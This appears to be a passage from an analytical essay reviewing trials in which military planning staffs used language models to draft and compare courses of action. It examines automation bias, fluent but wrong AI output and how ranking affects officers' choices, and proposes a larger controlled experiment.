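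Wilcox and Metcalf believe the gap arose because language models cannot reason their way to something without precedent in their data. One omission by GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Taiwan also appears in what a model learns about China, so a different question might have led GPT-4o to mention it. The omission still matters for anyone who relies on a list of options, ranked or not, because officers can compare only the plans that they have thought of or the model has listed.

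### Marines who asked for help early

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–2025 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the model most in mission analysis, the step before officers develop courses of action, and less afterwards.

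The students who kept using it in later steps said they got better answers. They may have improved with practice, or those who were getting poor answers may have stopped using it, and a survey of the remaining users cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Chapa and Cantu think the tool was most obviously valuable in mission analysis because planners need many new ideas at that step, and later arrange and narrow them. Their other observations suggest further reasons. Students were keener to use the model when working outside their own field. An artillery officer said he was more eager to consult it when he was assigned to be a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students had jobs that matched their expertise and felt little need for it. Members of small groups also tended to ask each other instead.

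Officers thus used the model most readily where they knew least and were least able to spot a bad answer. This suggests that the readers most interested in a model's list of options may also be the most likely to judge the options by their presentation. Use of the model also fell, and if few students consulted it when they compared courses of action, the exercises can provide little evidence of how it affected their recommendations.

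Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to use AI more consistently. They propose workflows that require or encourage members to compare their own analysis with AI-generated recommendations in every phase, using prompts the team leader has prepared. They also suggest fixed checkpoints, including initial mission analysis, comparison of courses of action and risk assessment.

Such a comparison is most useful if the officers have already ranked the courses themselves. The proposal implies that they do some analysis before they see the machine's, but it does not require them to commit to a ranking first. A team could also keep the checkpoint without the machine's ranking by asking the model what the staff has overlooked in each course.

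### A brigade that wrote its own courses

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI more heavily, but not to choose its plan. The brigade was training at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, which hosts large field exercises. Three captains from its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the exercise for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their plans officer worked out the courses of action at a map with the commander and the operations officer, without using AI.

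AI then helped turn their plans into documents. In one case the plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. An AI tool worked from the transcript, and 30 minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format. Other tools picked out tasks and deadlines from the division's order, drafted parts of the mission analysis and built timelines. Within an hour of receiving its mission, the brigade sent its battalions a warning order so they could start preparing.

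The staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Army planners try to use no more than a third of the available time, so that subordinate units have the other two-thirds. A 23-hour planning cycle meets that rule if the operation starts at least 69 hours after the brigade receives its mission.

The captains say this was much faster than most brigades manage, but they had no comparison brigade, and an experienced staff might have been fast without AI. They also took part in the work they are judging. If AI did save them several hours of typing and formatting, a staff could use that time to war-game another course of action instead of judging it by how its description reads.

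The executive officer, who coordinates the staff, used AI for a task closer to judgment. A tool wrote pointed questions about the plan, and the officer took them into a meeting. One question was about the brigade's biggest vulnerability while one unit passed through another's lines. Another was about what would happen to the plan for artillery fire if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

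A question leaves officers with more of the work than a finished plan does. To answer the question about artillery, someone has to trace the timetable and find out which guns would be firing at the wrong place. The pilots who drew their own routes noticed nearby storms for a similar reason. A staff that uses questions as the brigade did can therefore draw on a model's knowledge without receiving a recommendation or a set of ready-made courses of action.

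Questions can still favour one course over another. If a model raises nine problems with a northern attack and two with a southern one, the staff may conclude that the northern attack is worse, when the model might have found more problems only because the officers described that attack at greater length. The brigade's examples avoid this difficulty because they test a single plan. A staff that wanted to use questions when comparing courses could ask the same ones about every course.

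### Errors in good prose

The brigade's tools also made mistakes. They gave units the wrong designations and inverted phase lines, which are map lines that units use to coordinate movement. They generated plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Some of their travel time estimates were off by 30 to 60 minutes.

The captains call this problem "hidden confidence", because the text was grammatical and properly formatted even where it was false. A hurried human draft often looks hurried, which warns the reader to check it, but an AI draft may give no such warning. The section chiefs caught these errors by checking every output before treating it as correct. The captains could list only the errors that somebody found, so their account cannot show how many got through.

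Such an error could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose two attacks on a bridge are otherwise equal, and the AI's drafts give a travel time of 3 hours 10 minutes for the northern route and 3 hours 40 minutes for the southern one. The staff prefers the northern attack because it is half an hour faster. If the northern figure is 45 minutes too low, the southern attack is 15 minutes faster. The officers have then chosen the wrong plan by their own criterion, even though they applied it correctly and the model recommended neither attack.

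Hiding the machine's ranking does nothing about this, and may make the officers feel safer than they are. A staff that ranks machine-written courses of action itself has to check the facts its ranking depends on, starting with those that separate the top two.

### Two students against fourteen

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and Major Skyler Kepley, reports a trial at the Army Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers. Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way with minimal help from AI, while two others used Palantir's Vantage platform to build four AI agents. One agent covered tasks, constraints and risks, another covered intelligence, a third combined their output, and a fourth compiled the briefing.

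The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time building the agents. The larger group's time included rehearsals, while the pair's covered only setting up the agents and generating the products, so these figures overstate the saving if officers also have to check and rehearse the machine's briefing.

Weist and Kepley scored the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the students' version. The figure rose to 90 per cent when they left out slides that depended on graphics, since the agents could describe a map overlay but not draw one. They describe no independent graders. Equivalence is an odd measure of quality because it treats the students' work as perfect. If the AI's analysis were better than the students', it would lose marks for being different, and a mistake that both made would not lower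 the score. Weist and Kepley did find the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students', but the AI left out some elements, such as risk assessments. They traced these omissions to gaps in its instructions.

The trial stopped at mission analysis, so neither team developed or chose a course of action. But the third agent proposed criteria for evaluating courses of action, and these could influence a later choice more than any label on the screen.

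A staff might score two plans for a river crossing on three criteria, each out of ten. Plan A gets 8 for speed, 7 for simplicity and 4 for ease of supply, a total of 19. Plan B gets 5, 6 and 9, a total of 20. If a model suggests surprise instead of ease of supply, and the plans score 7 and 5 for it, Plan A wins by 22 to 16. Even if a second model then presented both plans in random order and identical formats, the first model's choice of criteria would already have determined the ranking. The commander's approval of the criteria is a safeguard only if the commander also sees the criteria the model left out.

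Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), which Weist and Kepley wrote with Major Braxton Musgrove, describes a related trial at the college. The staff developed two courses of action and had an AI decide the results of each turn in the war game. For the first course, the officers gave the AI a detailed account of every friendly action. Its results consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to correct them. For the second course, the officers ran two AI agents side by side, giving one the same kind of detailed account and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The officers judged the second agent's results far more realistic.

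In the comparison step, a course described in detail could therefore do better in the war game than one described briefly, simply because of how the officers wrote the prompt. A longer description can sway a human reader, and here it seems to have affected the results of the model testing the plan. Officers could reduce the problem by describing every course in the same format and running each one with both kinds of prompt to see whether the winner changes.

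In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI left the friendly force with 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 per cent. The officers thought this too optimistic. The AI attributed the result to strong air and artillery support, and the officers realised they had assumed that the support would have little effect. They ran the turn again with weaker support:

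| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and his colleagues say this proved the AI's logic sound. The results did move in a sensible direction, and the exchange exposed an assumption that the staff had not examined, but neither shows that 75 per cent was right. A staff that drops an objection after reading a fluent explanation may have learned something or may have just given in, and only an independent estimate of the losses could show which.

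### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have given military staffs the same AI-written courses of action with and without a ranking. Nor does any seem to have recorded how often a staff recommended the course that the model listed first or described at greatest length. More trials like these four would not fill that gap. For example, repeating the 101st's use of AI would not show how officers choose from machine-written lists, because they would be choosing among their own plans.

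The closest example comes from real planning at U.S. Forces Japan. Denzel, a Marine planner on the staff, says in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) that his team used language models to produce several definitions of the command's roles and missions. Each was coherent but failed somewhere, usually by making one role subordinate to another. The planners recommended that the commander accept three separate roles that did not fit into one structure, rather than picking the best definition or presenting the leading ones as options.

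The staff in this case received several AI-generated alternatives, rejected them all and still made a recommendation, which shows that unranked AI options can be compatible with the staff's duty to recommend. But this is one participant's account, and the alternatives were ways of describing a headquarters, which can't be war-gamed the way two plans for attacking a bridge can. Denzel also says he has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

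He argues that AI "cannot rank what should prevail". A model can produce a ranking, but he means that priorities among competing objectives come from the commander's authority, not from the data. This is a good reason for a machine not to decide whether an alliance matters more than readiness, but a weaker reason for it to withhold an estimate of which river crossing is more likely to succeed.

A British experiment measured performance more carefully, though its participants were ten employees of a defence company who had no military experience. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) had them protect a simulated site from intruders and other threats. In half the sessions, a language model suggested one next step at a time. When threats came quickly, participants investigated 67 per cent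 of them with the assistant and 84 per cent without it, but resolved about the same share either way. They spent around a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's dense text, and several options could have taken longer to read.

A trial with staffs could use measurements from medicine. In the sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues recorded how often physicians chose the treatment that the AI recommended. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose it in 27 per cent of decisions, while unaided physicians chose the same treatment in 8 per cent. A trial with staffs would also need the unaided figure, because a staff that recommends the model's top option may have reached the same view without the model's influence.

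In a military version, experimenters could prepare four courses of action for each problem and have outside officers rate them beforehand. Every staff would get the same four. One group of staffs would see the model's ranking, and another would see the courses in random order and a common format. The experimenters would record each staff's criteria, the courses it war-gamed and its final recommendation.

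Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose staffs recommend the model's favourite 60 per cent of the time when they see its ranking and 40 per cent when they do not. For a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold, the number of staffs in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

which comes to about 95. With four officers in each staff, the two groups would need 760 officers. Giving every staff six problems would help, though a staff's choices on different problems are likely to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, six problems are worth about three independent ones, and 64 staffs with 256 officers would be enough.

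Members of a staff argue with each other, which might correct one officer's bias or spread it to the rest. Testing officers one at a time would be easier but would miss this effect. Researchers can recruit military volunteers, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public in a survey experiment on automation bias. Military colleges already divide their students into planning teams. They could assemble 64 staffs over several years if they gave each team the same problems and recorded what it saw and recommended.
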